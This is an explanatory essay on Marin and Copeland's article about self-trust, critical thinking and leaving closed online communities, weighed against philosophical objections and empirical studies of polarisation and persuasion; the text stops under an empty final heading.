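# Marin and Copeland on self-trust and critical thinking online

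## Why critical thinking is offered as the way out of closed online communities

*Self-Trust and Critical Thinking Online* is an article by Lavinia Marin and S. M. Copeland, who work on the ethics and philosophy of technology at Delft University of Technology. It belongs to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge from and with one another. The journal *Social Epistemology* published the article online on 15 December 2022 and later included it in volume 38, issue 6 (pages 696–708).

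Marin and Copeland were responding to distrust of science on social media, with vaccines as their main example. A popular answer is to ask users to think more critically. Marin and Copeland share this aim but doubt that a person can reach it alone. In their view, people can think critically about their online communities only if they trust their own judgement, and they come to trust it through how others treat them.

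### The hope attached to critical thinking

Proposals for countering false claims about science focus on either platforms or users. Platforms such as Facebook use algorithms to detect suspect posts, then delete or flag them. Marin and Copeland think this cannot be enough because the company does the judging, and users who had no say in its standards have little reason to cooperate. Other proposals aim to improve users' skills. European Union institutions, for instance, have called for schools to teach young people to separate fact from opinion online, recognise propaganda and resist indoctrination.

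Scholars use "critical thinking" loosely, to mean a set of skills, a disposition, or virtues such as curiosity and intellectual courage. Marin and Copeland take their definition from Richard Paul and Linda Elder, who describe it as "self-directed, self-disciplined, self-monitored, and self-corrective thinking" aimed at its own improvement. They add the philosopher Harvey Siegel's view that a critical thinker is "appropriately moved by reasons", following reasons over their own biases and wishes. Such a person is hard to manipulate but changes their mind when there is good reason to.

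The hope that critical thinking can lead people out of closed online communities follows from its definition. On this view, a user with basic critical thinking skills keeps analysing the claims that circulate in an anti-science group until they turn out to contradict one another or the facts. The user then rejects the claims and begins to keep a distance from the people who taught them, without needing anyone's help. Marin and Copeland suspect that this is too optimistic, though they mention one case in its favour. Judah Kreinbrook wrote an online essay about using critical thinking to grow out of childhood anti-vaccination beliefs, but one success is little evidence of how often the method works.

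Marin and Copeland want critical thinking to give users epistemic agency, the capacity to form, judge and answer for their own beliefs. Users should have enough of it to notice that they are in a closed community, work out what kind it is, and then knowingly leave or stay. This aim is more modest than getting everyone to leave, since staying can count as a success.

### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

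Marin and Copeland combine two ideas under the name "epistemic bubble". The older one comes from the logician John Woods, who in 2005 described people as being in a bubble when they cannot tell knowing something from thinking they know it. Arfini and Magnani explain the reasoning in *An Eco-Cognitive Model of Ignorance Immunization*. Doubt is irritating, and forming a belief ends the irritation and lets a person act. But a false belief feels just like knowledge to the person who holds it. Belief is necessary for knowledge, but once settled it also removes the motive to check. Everyone is in this kind of bubble, with or without the internet.

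The other idea is the epistemic bubble, which Nguyen defines in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* as a social structure that omits relevant sources, often without anyone intending it. Nguyen imagines a Facebook feed made up entirely of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. Its reader hears all about new opera and ballet but misses the latest developments in rap and the country's slide into fascism. The feed's coverage is poor even though no one in it has lied. A feed like this can also inflate its reader's confidence. Friends whom a person chose because they agree will keep agreeing, so treating each of them as fresh evidence is like checking a headline against more copies of the same newspaper.

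An echo chamber is a community that teaches its members to distrust outsiders and rely on its own authorities. Nguyen's example, which draws on research by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Cappella, is the followers of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh. Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media as a whole, gave listeners a private vocabulary, and explained opposing views in ways that also cast doubt on the integrity of anyone who held them. A follower could read several newspapers a day and stay in the echo chamber, having already been given a reason to disbelieve them.

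Marin and Copeland adopt these terms but distinguish them less sharply. They write that both structures make it hard to trust outsiders, whereas Nguyen holds that people in a bubble have no prior reason to dismiss an outsider they meet. They also describe a bubble as turning into an echo chamber once it cultivates sameness and deference. The distinction matters because Nguyen thinks that supplying missing information can burst a bubble but may reinforce an echo chamber.

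### Learning to be critical from the wrong people

Marin and Copeland raise two objections to the hope that skilled users will reason their way out of closed online communities. One concerns where the skill comes from. People learn to weigh reasons through many exchanges with others, in and out of school. Marin and Copeland see a paradox here, that "one becomes autonomous through dependence". Needing teachers does not by itself prevent independent thinking, just as a swimmer who needed lessons can still swim unaided. It becomes a problem only when the teachers are bad and the pupil cannot tell.

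The other objection is that online groups pass on standards of judgement as well as claims. Marin and Copeland draw on Alkis Kotsonis, who describes social media as inadvertent educators. A parent-teacher association that meets in person has a fixed time and topic, but on WhatsApp it has neither, and its members can end up learning about vaccine safety or home remedies for COVID-19 from people they joined for other reasons. They also pick up a sense of which sources to trust and what a sensible person doubts.

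Marin and Copeland contrast closed online communities with offline groups, which they think mostly reinforce beliefs that members already hold. The contrast seems exaggerated, because families and churches also teach standards of judgement. Kreinbrook, for example, was brought up to reject vaccines.

Marin and Copeland build their argument around an imaginary newcomer who had little training in critical thinking at school and takes cues from whoever is around. The newcomer joins an anti-vaccine group on social media. Its members tell the newcomer that being critical means distrusting official news and publications, because these come from the establishment and are paid for by drug companies. So the newcomer learns to check who is behind an article and to reject it if there is a link to a company or an institution.

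A newcomer to a closed online community does much of what a good teacher would recommend, such as checking sources, asking who benefits and refusing to defer to authority. But they never ask whether this procedure is any good. The more diligently they apply it, the more evidence they discard and the deeper they go into the group, although persistence was supposed to help them leave.

A defender of critical thinking could reply that the newcomer is not a critical thinker by Siegel's definition, since someone appropriately moved by reasons would look at an article's evidence as well as its publisher. The example would then show a lack of critical thinking, not a flaw in the ideal. Marin and Copeland can accept most of this, and they do say that earlier training would have put the newcomer in a better position. They object to the advice to think more critically, which is of little use to people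 who believe they already do when everyone they might ask agrees.

The example is strongest for a person who has no other teachers. Many members of such groups presumably also have a doctor, colleagues and relatives who disagree with them, and Marin and Copeland give no evidence on how often a group supplies someone's first standards. The anti-vaccine group is also an echo chamber rather than a bubble by Nguyen's definition, because distrust of outsiders is the first thing its members teach.

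### Can people see their own bubble?

Marin and Copeland argue that people must be aware that they are in a bubble before they can choose whether to stay, but they also accept that, on Woods's definition, people in a bubble cannot be aware of it.

According to Figà Talamanca and Arfini (2022), in *Through the Newsfeed Glass*, a person cannot separate knowledge from mere belief at the moment of believing, but can do so afterwards, through experience or through what others say. Arfini and Magnani add that the view from outside is much clearer: someone blind to their own overconfidence can often spot a friend's. Even self-examination can help in a bubble in Nguyen's sense. A user can go through the accounts they follow and notice that none belongs to a doctor, even before identifying any false belief.

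Woods's definition is therefore compatible with Marin and Copeland's argument. If anything, it supports the argument, since it makes other people necessary for self-correction. However, Figà Talamanca and Arfini hold that revising a belief only moves a person from one bubble of Woods's kind into another, so nobody escapes permanently.

Marin and Copeland also warn that a challenge to someone's beliefs may not lead them to question those beliefs. In their example, Anna, who lives in an isolated religious community, gives directions to a man who wears eyeliner and nail polish. He does not fit what she thinks she knows about men, and the meeting makes her uncomfortable. But she can dismiss him as an exception and keep her idea of masculinity, perhaps more firmly than before. The problem is worse in an echo chamber, because members have already learned to ignore the people whose objections could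 help them.

### How closed are online communities?

Marin and Copeland also claim that epistemic bubbles multiply on social media to an unprecedented extent and are "notoriously difficult to exit", partly because algorithms draw users into like-minded groups. They cite no study for this, and Nguyen, whose concept they use, calls bubbles "relatively fragile". Figà Talamanca and Arfini reviewed the research in 2022 and concluded that most of it had found that algorithms did very little to seclude users. Users did meet opposing views, and some went looking for them.

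Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure echo chambers. According to the survey *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), they often calculate the share of opposing posts among those a user sees, and commonly treat a low share as evidence of an echo chamber. In Nguyen's terms, this figure can show omission at most, because it doesn't measure whom the user trusts.

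In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) used 2020 data on every active adult Facebook user in the United States. Most, but not all, of what people saw came from like-minded sources, although political information and news made up only a small fraction of it. During that year's presidential election, the researchers also reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users, who then saw more from sources on the other side.

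In *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem*, Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2026) compared whole platforms. They collected links to news sites from posts about the 2020 and 2024 American elections and placed each site on a scale from left to right. They covered Facebook, Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in both years, and Bluesky and Truth Social in 2024. Bluesky's users leaned strongly left and Truth Social's far right. Twitter's users had moved right since 2020, but Twitter and Bluesky users in 2024, taken together, resembled Twitter's 2020 users. This is what we would expect if people had left to join more like-minded users, though the data cannot prove it.

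Di Martino and colleagues also followed 6,786 people who had posted on Twitter at least ten times in each election year. Of those who leaned left in 2020, 96.2% still did in 2024, compared with 87.4% of those who leaned right. These percentages alone don't show entrenchment, because a simulation in which each user's leaning varied only at random gave 90.9% and 88.1%. Only the left-leaning users were more consistent than chance would predict. The data cover what people shared, not what they saw, and exclude anyone who quit Twitter between 2020 and 2024.

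Departures matter elsewhere too. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of Reddit debates about Britain's exit from the European Union, attributes shifts in polarisation to who stays and who leaves, not to changes of opinion. Well-connected users doubled the odds that a peripheral user would come back, while people who took part only in the most heavily anti-Brexit discussions were less likely to return. *Effects of Algorithmic Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (2025) compares people who came to Reddit's r/conspiracy forum after the arrest of the financier Jeffrey Epstein with those who came after his death, when Reddit's homepage was showing the forum to a wide audience. The later arrivals dropped out much sooner.

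Reddit may be unusually open, however. Earlier research cited in *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) found that like-minded users clustered together on Facebook and Twitter but hardly at all on Reddit. Telegram channels are at the closed end of the range, since they broadcast one way to subscribers who chose them, and nothing in their design exposes anyone to opposing posts.

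The closest match to Marin and Copeland's newcomer comes from Japan. Seki, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire*, traced a rumour on X in 2024 that people vaccinated against COVID-19 "shed" substances that harm the unvaccinated. They gathered 109,170 posts and 478,089 reposts, and grouped posts that the same users had reposted. Almost all the posts in the resulting network fell into two clusters, one spreading the rumour and the other denying it. On 21 October, national media reported that three Japanese medical societies had rejected the rumour.

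Seki and colleagues then compared the 40 days before the autumn vaccination programme began with the 40 days from that news onwards. Of the 43,034 users compared, 77 (0.18%) went from reposting the rumour to reposting its denial, and 15,071 (35.0%) went from reposting the rumour to reposting nothing on the subject. At most 20,845 users had reposted anything from the rumour's cluster in the earlier period, so at least 72% of its supporters stopped reposting on the subject, and at most about 0.5% switched to reposting the denial.

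Going by these numbers, people drift out of such discussions easily but hardly ever cross to the other side. The numbers should be read with caution because the topic was fading anyway, a repost does not always signal agreement, and the drug company Meiji Seika Pharma cooperated in the research, though the researchers state that it had no role in the design or analysis. The counts also don't measure how many people left in Marin and Copeland's sense, by judging their community and then deciding to leave. A user who stopped reposting may have come to doubt the rumour, lost interest in it, or kept reading the same accounts every day.

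## Self-trust as a product of relationships

Marin and Copeland have to explain how users can judge a community that has shaped their thinking. Their answer is self-trust, meaning confidence in one's own ability to judge within a given domain. They take the idea from bioethics, in particular from a 2000 chapter by Carolyn McLeod and Susan Sherwin about patients who face oppression.

McLeod and Sherwin hold a relational view of autonomy, in which the ability to govern oneself depends on relationships and social conditions. They were arguing against an older view that autonomous people make up their minds free of outside influence. The older view applies poorly when other people have already narrowed someone's options. In a patriarchal society, for example, the choices that show women's independence can also reduce their freedom, because they still have to live in that society afterwards. Marin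 and Copeland think it would be untrue and unjust to say that these women cannot be autonomous, and would rather ask how people in such a position can gain autonomy.

### How others build and weaken self-trust

A patient deciding about her treatment has to trust that she can choose well and act on her choice, and that the judgements behind it are sound. Oppression can leave her with too little practice in all of this. Other people may rarely let her make decisions, or may not respect the ones she makes. Or a doctor may offer her two treatments but regard only one as the right answer, so she learns whether she has conformed but not whether she reasoned well.

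In *Self-Trust and Reproductive Autonomy*, McLeod (2002) later described how doctors' authority and unequal power between the sexes can weaken women's trust in their ability to choose by their own values. According to Perry's review of the book, McLeod works from women's accounts of miscarriage, assisted reproduction and prenatal screening. Such accounts can make the mechanism believable, but we cannot tell from them how common it is.

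According to McLeod and Sherwin, self-trust depends on others both causally and constitutively. People learn to trust their abilities by using them, and they need others to give them chances to do so, which makes the dependence causal. It is also constitutive because others' recognition of a person's self-trust is part of that self-trust. The person therefore loses some of it when others withdraw their recognition, whereas confidence that others only caused can last without their support.

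The constitutive claim is harder to establish. When someone's confidence fades because friends have stopped encouraging them, the encouragement may have been only a continuing cause of the confidence, not part of it. Marin and Copeland accept both claims, but their argument that communities shape their members' judgement needs only the causal one. If the constitutive claim is true, leaving a community is harder than they acknowledge. A member whose self-trust consists partly in the group's recognition would lose some of that trust by leaving, and might first need other people to turn to.

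### When self-trust is appropriate

Marin and Copeland follow the philosopher Karen Jones, who in 2012 described intellectual self-trust as optimism about one's competence in a particular domain. Self-trust is appropriate if and only if the optimism matches the competence, so more of it is not always better. A nurse can be right to trust her reading of a dosage chart while doubting her reading of a contract.

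Jones also holds that self-trust requires a gap between a first impression and a belief. Suppose a parent reads that a vaccine harmed a child and finds the story convincing. If belief followed automatically, the parent could not decide whether to trust that reaction. Because people can reflect, the parent can stop and ask whether a moving story is a good guide to vaccine safety. Marin and Copeland apply this to communities, arguing that to get out of a bad one, members must examine both its claims and the methods they learned there for examining claims.

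Jones (2021), in *From Group Scaffolded Individual Self-Trust to Group Self-Trust*, explains the optimism as a pattern in what a person counts as a reason to reconsider. People with too much self-trust seldom see such reasons, while people in a crisis of self-trust see them everywhere.

### The argument step by step

Marin and Copeland's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To judge an online community, a member has to judge its standards as well as its claims.
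2. To do this autonomously, the member needs self-trust.
3. People gain self-trust through how others treat them.
4. For many users, the others who matter are the members of the community itself.
5. So whether these users can think critically about the community depends on their relationships within it.

Marin and Copeland make their own argument for the claim about standards, using the example of the newcomer to an anti-vaccine group. They borrow the links between self-trust and autonomy, and between self-trust and other people, from McLeod and Sherwin, who were writing about patients. Marin and Copeland cite no study of whether social media users with more self-trust are better at judging their groups.

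Marin and Copeland's own claim, that users depend on the community itself, is the weakest. By the time most adults join a Facebook group, parents, teachers and employers have spent decades treating them as competent or incompetent. Marin and Copeland even say in a note that once other people's trust has got us started, we should trust ourselves by default. This makes it unclear why self-trust would still depend on the group. Jones's point about domains offers the best answer. A confident accountant may never have had to judge a claim about vaccine safety, and the group may be the first place where anyone asks for their opinion on one.

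But it isn't obvious which domain matters. Judging whether a vaccine is safe takes medical knowledge, while most newcomers already have the ordinary experience of people needed to judge whether a group deals honestly with objections. Levy's *Against Intellectual Autonomy* (2023) cites research on cults which found that conflicts with members' own moral values did more to make them leave than the implausibility of the beliefs. If online groups are similar, a user could judge one well without any confidence about vaccines.

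The word "autonomously" also needs a careful definition. In 2004 John Christman questioned whether theorists of relational autonomy should tie it to specific conditions of success. If independence from authority is one of those conditions, someone who thinks for years and then joins a religious order that demands obedience is not autonomous, however carefully they chose. Marin and Copeland reply that by autonomy they mean only the ability to examine an online bubble and get out of it. This answers the objection, because a member who could leave but knowingly stays still counts as autonomous. However, Marin and Copeland can then no longer rely on what philosophers have said about autonomy in general, and they need evidence that self-trust helps people examine and leave online bubbles.

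### Are online communities like oppressive ones?

Marin and Copeland suggest that bubbles can affect autonomy much as oppression does. But in explaining the comparison, they mostly describe echo chambers, where the stress on authority and sameness gives members few chances to practise judgement. Members rely on a few leading figures to assess information, and some come to doubt themselves. This doesn't have to happen in a bubble in Nguyen's sense, because a reader whose feed happens to omit doctors, for example, can still argue with everyone in it.

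It is also easier for a user to leave a Telegram channel than for a patient to leave a health system, let alone a patriarchal society. Marin and Copeland could answer that they are concerned with users' ability to judge whether to leave rather than their freedom to do so. That is fair, but being able to leave easily also gives users other places to practise judgement, which patients under oppression lack. The comparison with patients works best for users whose family and friends all belong to the same group.

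Overconfidence is a more serious problem for the comparison. Oppression, as McLeod and Sherwin describe it, leaves people with too little self-trust, whereas many members of anti-science groups seem to have too much. Marin and Copeland reply that members who pride themselves on being critical thinkers tend to parrot the group's arguments and have not reached its conclusions by their own judgement, which would mean that they trust the group rather than themselves.

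This may be true of some members, but it doesn't fit the newcomer Marin and Copeland describe very well. The newcomer exercises judgement by checking who is behind an article and then rejecting it, and other members presumably approve. By McLeod and Sherwin's account, this kind of practice and encouragement builds self-trust.

### The case for trusting oneself less

If overconfidence is the usual problem, perhaps lay people should defer more and trust themselves less. Michael Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, compares three ways for an ordinary person to approach a public controversy. They can accept what most experts believe, suspend judgement, or weigh the evidence without relying on anyone's authority. Huemer calls the last of these critical thinking and argues that it is usually worse than the others at reaching true beliefs and avoiding false ones.

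Huemer imagines two measuring devices, one accurate 80% of the time and the other 60%. Anyone who can use only one should choose the more accurate, even if the other is their own eyes. He treats experts as the more accurate device when they agree on a question. A lay person who studies the evidence therefore gains nothing by reaching the same conclusion as the experts, and is probably wrong if they reach a different one.

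On Huemer's figures, if the question has a yes-or-no answer and the devices err independently, they will disagree in 44 cases out of 100 on average. The better device will be right in 32 of those 44, or about 73%. When the experts disagree, Huemer recommends suspending judgement, because a lay person is unlikely to succeed where they have failed.

Huemer argues against combining the experts' opinions with one's own. He says that a single lay opinion deserves very little weight beside those of many experts, and that people are tempted to give their own too much.

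Marin and Copeland cite Huemer for the idea that critical thinkers rank their own reasoned judgements above those of experts. Huemer's point is slightly different. He says few professors would adopt a theory of ethics just because a diligent undergraduate had reached it by careful reasoning, yet they tell the undergraduate to rely on that same reasoning. He finds it hard to see why the method should give the student, but nobody else, a good reason to believe the conclusion.

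Levy objects to the ideal of intellectual autonomy itself. When people on social media tell others to "do your own research", educated critics tend to mock them for not having done any. Levy takes this as a sign that the critics accept the ideal too. Levy would replace autonomy with intellectual interdependence, Heather Battaly's term for a disposition to think with other people and consult them.

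Battaly wants to keep both autonomy and interdependence as virtues. She sees an excess of autonomy in, for example, a person who firmly believes that there is, or isn't, sophisticated intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, although nobody can yet answer the question reliably. Levy responds that a lay person could learn only from experts that the question is open, so the person's real fault is not consulting them.

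Thomas Grundmann (2021), in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, suggests that the ideal of unrestricted critical thinking is partly to blame for public distrust of experts. Some early evidence is consistent with this. In two pilot studies and the first results of a larger series, reported in *The Pitfalls of Epistemic Autonomy without Intellectual Humility*, Beebe (2024) found that self-reliance without humility led to more belief in misinformation, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, and to less trust in scientific experts. These findings support Matheson's view, defended in *Epistemic Autonomy & Intellectual Humility*, that the two virtues in his title need each other. They do not show that self-trust in Jones's sense is harmful, because people can be self-reliant at any level of competence.

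Humility may not be enough either. In *Intellectual humility as a tool to combat false beliefs*, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2024) found moderate support for the idea that humility helps people revise their beliefs, but suggested that other ways of combating false beliefs may be preferable.

The internet may make the problem worse. In *Trust and Testimonial Arrogance in the Digital Era*, Prijić-Samaržija (2025) uses "testimonial arrogance" to mean unfounded confidence in one's ability to judge what other people say. When people can look anything up, they easily mistake what is on the internet for what they know. Prijić-Samaržija describes a vicious circle in which time online makes people more arrogant, and their arrogance makes arrogant behaviour seem more acceptable to others. She argues for this philosophically rather than measuring it, and warns against blaming online communication alone.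 Still, the argument fits the people who refused to check their views on vaccines during the pandemic and called this autonomous, critical thinking.

### Knowing when to follow others

Marin and Copeland reply to the case for deference that self-trust includes knowing one's limits, and therefore knowing when to follow others. Most people with an appropriate level of self-trust about vaccines will trust themselves little on the subject and will ask a doctor.

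Deference also takes judgement. Huemer accepts that lay people may do better by thinking for themselves if they have good reason to believe that the experts are biased. Members of anti-vaccine groups believe they are in this position. They cannot find out whether they are right just by deferring, because they would first have to decide whom to defer to. Levy's interdependent thinkers likewise look for signs of competence, consensus and shared values before they accept a claim. Levy adds that people who have gradually lost confidence for lack of recognition cannot take part in thinking with others, which is close to McLeod and Sherwin's point about patients.

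Marin and Copeland can therefore agree with Huemer that lay people should seldom trust their own view of immunology over the experts', as long as those people trust themselves enough to choose their experts. But this answer works only if people's self-trust matches their competence. Marin and Copeland's definition of an epistemically virtuous community requires members to develop "enough self-trust" to choose for themselves whether to stay or leave, which sets a minimum level of self-trust but no maximum.

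In an invented example, a newcomer to a group judges whether each of 100 claims about vaccines is true, and estimates how many of these judgements are correct. The newcomer takes this test on joining and again six months later. In one version, the other members praise everything the newcomer says against vaccines. In the other, they ask for reasons and point out mistakes.

| Invented figures | Correct judgements | Newcomer's estimate | Estimate minus correct |
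|---|---:|---:|---:|
| On joining | 55 | 50 | −5 |
| After six months of praise | 45 | 85 | +40 |
| After six months of questions and corrections | 65 | 70 | +5 |

Suppose that newcomers dare to question a group only once they expect to judge at least 60 claims correctly. Both groups then give newcomers enough self-trust to do so, although praise has left the newcomer more confident and less competent. Even if the praised newcomer had improved to 60 correct judgements, the estimate would still be 25 too high, much further off than at the start.

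Marin and Copeland probably mean to exclude this case, since they quote Jones's condition and ask for "the right kind of interactions". But a community then has to improve its members' competence as well as their confidence, and McLeod and Sherwin's account mainly explains the confidence. Jones suggests how the two could rise together. People who know that others will trust what they say tend to take more care, for instance by thinking before they repost something, which makes them more reliable. But Jones doesn't think this guarantees that their confidence will match their competence better, because a person may have had too much self-trust to begin with.

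Too much self-trust could even defeat the purpose Marin and Copeland have for it. If Jones is right that people who trust themselves too much seldom see reasons to reconsider, the praised newcomer has the confidence to question the group but is less likely than before to see any need to.

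## Critical engagement and the test of a good online community

Marin and Copeland define "critical engagement" as a property that interactions in an online community have when they foster "epistemic self-trust" in its members. Suppose a member of a parents' group says that a vaccine is dangerous, and another member asks how she knows and takes her answer seriously. That exchange has the property if it helps her trust her own judgement. A whole community can also have it, if its members usually treat one another this way.

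Marin and Copeland prefer the term "critical engagement" to "critical thinking" because they think that what users do on social media matters more than what goes on in their heads. They draw on David Kary, who argues that people who weigh reasons in public improve the discussion for everyone, even if they reach the wrong conclusion. They do this by encouraging intellectual courage and making minority views heard. However, Marin and Copeland only partly shift the focus from thought to behaviour, because self-trust is a state of mind. Someone can ask good questions every day while privately feeling unable to judge the answers.

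Marin and Copeland think an online community succeeds if its members engage critically with one another and gain enough self-trust that they "could autonomously choose to exit or stay". A community can pass this test even if no one leaves, and can fail it if most members leave out of boredom.

### Two groups with the same beliefs

Imagine two Facebook groups of parents who all believe the measles vaccine does more harm than good. In one, the discussion group, anyone who makes a claim has to give reasons in their own words. When a father posts that his son fell ill a week after the injection, someone asks how many children of that age fall ill in any given week. In the other, the follower group, members answer the same post with a link to a video by Ruth, a former nurse who founded the group, and the moderators delete replies that question her.

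The discussion group does much better on Marin and Copeland's test, although both groups believe the same thing. A group that supports vaccination would also fail if its members only pasted statements from the health ministry. These results are awkward for an argument that began with distrust of science. Marin and Copeland could reply that the discussion group is more likely to correct itself in the long run. That may be true, but parents who all start from the same mistake can question one another for years without challenging it.

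### What an observer could measure

An observer could learn more from a group's posts than from counting departures, since people leave for many reasons. The observer could check how often members give reasons of their own, whether they answer when asked for reasons, and how moderators respond to objections.

Bevis, Schroeder and Yeomans (2026), in *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement*, used two methods that would help. They had software score conversations for receptive language, such as words of agreement and phrases that mark a claim as the speaker's opinion. At one site they asked people to guess their partners' views and compared the guesses with what the partners had reported. An observer could likewise ask members of the two parents' groups what doctors think about the measles vaccine. Members of the follower group might know only Ruth's version of what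 doctors think.

None of this measures self-trust. An observer who wanted to measure it would have to compare members' confidence with their competence, and ask what would make them leave and where they would go for information instead. Marin and Copeland do not say how much self-trust is enough.

Marin and Copeland's definitions also make their account hard to test. They define critical engagement by its effect on self-trust, but if critical engagement is whatever fosters self-trust, nobody could discover that it fails to do so. They also write that users need enough self-trust before they can engage critically with their community. This is harmless as a description of how people develop, since people can need some self-trust to begin and gain more by taking part, just as swimmers need some confidence to get into the water and gain more by swimming.

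An observer therefore needs a description of critical engagement that leaves out its effect. Marin and Copeland come close to giving one when they write that members should see each other as capable of reasoning and encourage each other to assess evidence for themselves. Research could test whether people treated this way gain self-trust, and whether they then become better at judging their community, and the answer to either question could be no.

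### Daryl Davis and the former climate change denier

Marin and Copeland offer two cases as evidence. One, taken from Battaly, is Daryl Davis, a Black American musician who talks with members of the Ku Klux Klan. Battaly stresses that Davis enters these conversations to make Klan members notice the contradictions in their beliefs, not to revise his own. Marin and Copeland are more interested in how he treats the Klan members. He holds them to the same standards as himself, goes through their arguments with them and does not talk down to them. Marin and Copeland think this increases the Klan members' self-trust, and that people change more deeply when they discover a mistake themselves than when someone tells them about it.

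Davis is an outsider, however, so his case supports contact between groups more than cultivation within one. The engagement is also not fully mutual, because he has no intention of changing his mind about white supremacy. Marin and Copeland give no evidence about the Klan members' self-trust, and any who left may have done so simply because they came to like Davis.

The other case is the philosopher Lee McIntyre's account of a man who used to deny climate change. The man changed his mind by reading and by surrounding himself with people who met his old views with respect, warmth and trust. McIntyre concludes that we get people to change their minds through personal relationships. But the man seems to have sought out these people himself, so he may already have been open to persuasion.

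We also hear about successes like these more often than about failures. Most of the climate researchers interviewed for *Coping with an antagonistic climate* (2025) had met someone, sometimes a relative, who did not believe in climate change. None could recall changing anyone's mind, even in a constructive conversation, and many avoided the subject to protect the relationship.

### Experiments on conversations across disagreement

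Controlled studies are better evidence than anecdotes, but they test Marin and Copeland's account only indirectly. They cover single conversations rather than communities, and none reports effects on self-trust.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, mainly studied AI but also tested human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text for typically about 14 minutes with someone trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. Randomly chosen lay people raised agreement by 4.7 points, and elite debaters by 8.3, relative to a chat about a neutral topic. Of the participants who had opposed the position, 24% to 34% ended up supporting it, depending on the kind of human persuader. Written conversation can clearly change opinions. But these persuaders could earn bonuses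 for persuading, and someone persuaded by a debater may be no better at judging the next argument.

Bevis and colleagues ran randomised experiments with 1,576 people, most of them in pairs who disagreed about subjects such as drug legalisation. In the pooled results, pairs who spoke felt they understood each other better than pairs who wrote (by 0.45 standard deviations) and reported less conflict (by 0.23), although the effect on conflict did not appear in every experiment. These findings matter for online groups because people in them mostly write. Receptive language was more strongly associated with good outcomes in writing than in speech, yet people used less of it when they wrote.

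Fasce, Mustață and colleagues (2025), in *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing*, worked with 30 Romanian family doctors and 334 patients hesitant about a vaccine. Some doctors learned motivational interviewing, in which they ask open questions, offer information with the patient's permission and accept that the patient decides. Others learned to show understanding of a patient's concerns and then explain why a particular belief was wrong. A third group received no training.

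Motivational interviewing is the closest of these methods to critical engagement, and it increased vaccination appointments by 34% compared with no training. The 28% increase for the refutational method was not statistically significant, although that method made patients more willing to get vaccinated. After the researchers adjusted for initial differences between patients and for differences between doctors, neither method had a significant effect on attitudes to vaccines. Some doctors also compared the methods to sales techniques, or to ways of "manipulating" patients in the right direction, and an observer who saw only the transcripts could easily mistake that approach for respect.

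There is some evidence in favour of criticism from within a group. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (2025) reports an experiment that used large language models and involved about 3,270 people in Britain and the United States. Those who received a counterargument from a supporter of their own party ended up less polarised than those who received one from anyone else. The evidence became weaker once the researchers corrected for the number of effects they tested.

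For *Listen for a change?*, Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) had trained canvassers hold video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomly varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant, and whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgement. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and these effects were still present five weeks later. Good listening improved people's view of the canvasser and made them think more about what they heard, but it did not make the story more persuasive. This counts against the idea that respectful treatment is what changes minds, though Marin and Copeland could answer that they want people to judge for themselves, whatever they conclude.

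Tausch, Birtel and colleagues (2024), in *A post-Brexit intergroup contact intervention reduces affective polarization between Leavers and Remainers*, arranged video conversations for 60 pairs of people, with each person talking to someone on the opposite side of Brexit. In 31 of the pairs, partners got to know each other, explained why they supported Leave or Remain under rules of respectful dialogue, and then worked together on a shared problem. The other pairs had a similar conversation that did not include Brexit. People who had discussed Brexit felt warmer towards the other side afterwards and were more willing to compromise, but a month later the researchers found no significant effects. People with more extreme views were more likely to drop out, and they probably most resemble members of closed communities.

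### Members who have already thought it through

Many members of anti-science groups already see themselves as critical thinkers. Marin and Copeland reply that such members tend to parrot their group's arguments. They add that someone like Davis can test this by asking a member to come up with reasons for a belief and work out how credible those reasons are.

The reply works well against the follower group, whose members have only Ruth's video. It fails for members who have investigated for themselves. Nguyen discusses the philosopher Quassim Cassam's fictional character Oliver, who believes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job. Oliver gladly gives reasons and points to evidence on conspiracy websites. Nguyen also describes a teenager who grew up in an echo chamber and is eager to learn. The teenager looks for new sources, investigates supposed experts and decides independently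 whether to believe them, but does so using background beliefs from the echo chamber.

Oliver and the teenager could both justify their beliefs to Davis at length. Marin and Copeland would have to criticize the two for having more confidence than competence, which is a different fault from parroting. Repeating other people's arguments is not always a fault. Nguyen points out that even climate scientists rely on statisticians, chemists and programmers whose work they cannot check. Most people who accept climate science have not thought the evidence through for themselves, and they are right to accept it.

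### Escape through an outsider

Nguyen thinks that leaving an echo chamber takes more than good reasoning, because people who grew up in one judge every new source by what they learned there. To undo this, they would have to suspend all their beliefs, especially those about whom to trust, and start again with the same tentative trust in everyone. Nguyen calls this a "social epistemic reboot". It resembles Descartes's plan to discard what he had learned as a child, except that people may rely on what others tell them and do not need certainty.

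The example is Derek Black, who grew up with a neo-Nazi father and became a teenage star of white nationalist radio. Almost everyone at college shunned Black, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, invited Black to Shabbat dinners and slowly gained Black's trust. Black then spent years building a new view of the world from sources as varied as rap, Arabic literature and mainstream news, and now speaks publicly against Nazism.

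Black first trusted an outsider and then had to doubt much of what had once seemed obvious, whereas Marin and Copeland start with members who learn to trust themselves. Self-trust may still have mattered later, when Black had to choose new sources. But the case reveals a gap in Marin and Copeland's account. They describe echo chambers as places with little critical engagement, so the people who most need self-trust are the least likely to get it from their community and have to get it from someone else.

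But trust in one outsider may not extend to others. When the climate researchers in *Coping with an antagonistic climate* told sceptics, particularly relatives, that scientists were trustworthy, the sceptics often replied, "well, I don't mean you".

### How groups support self-trust

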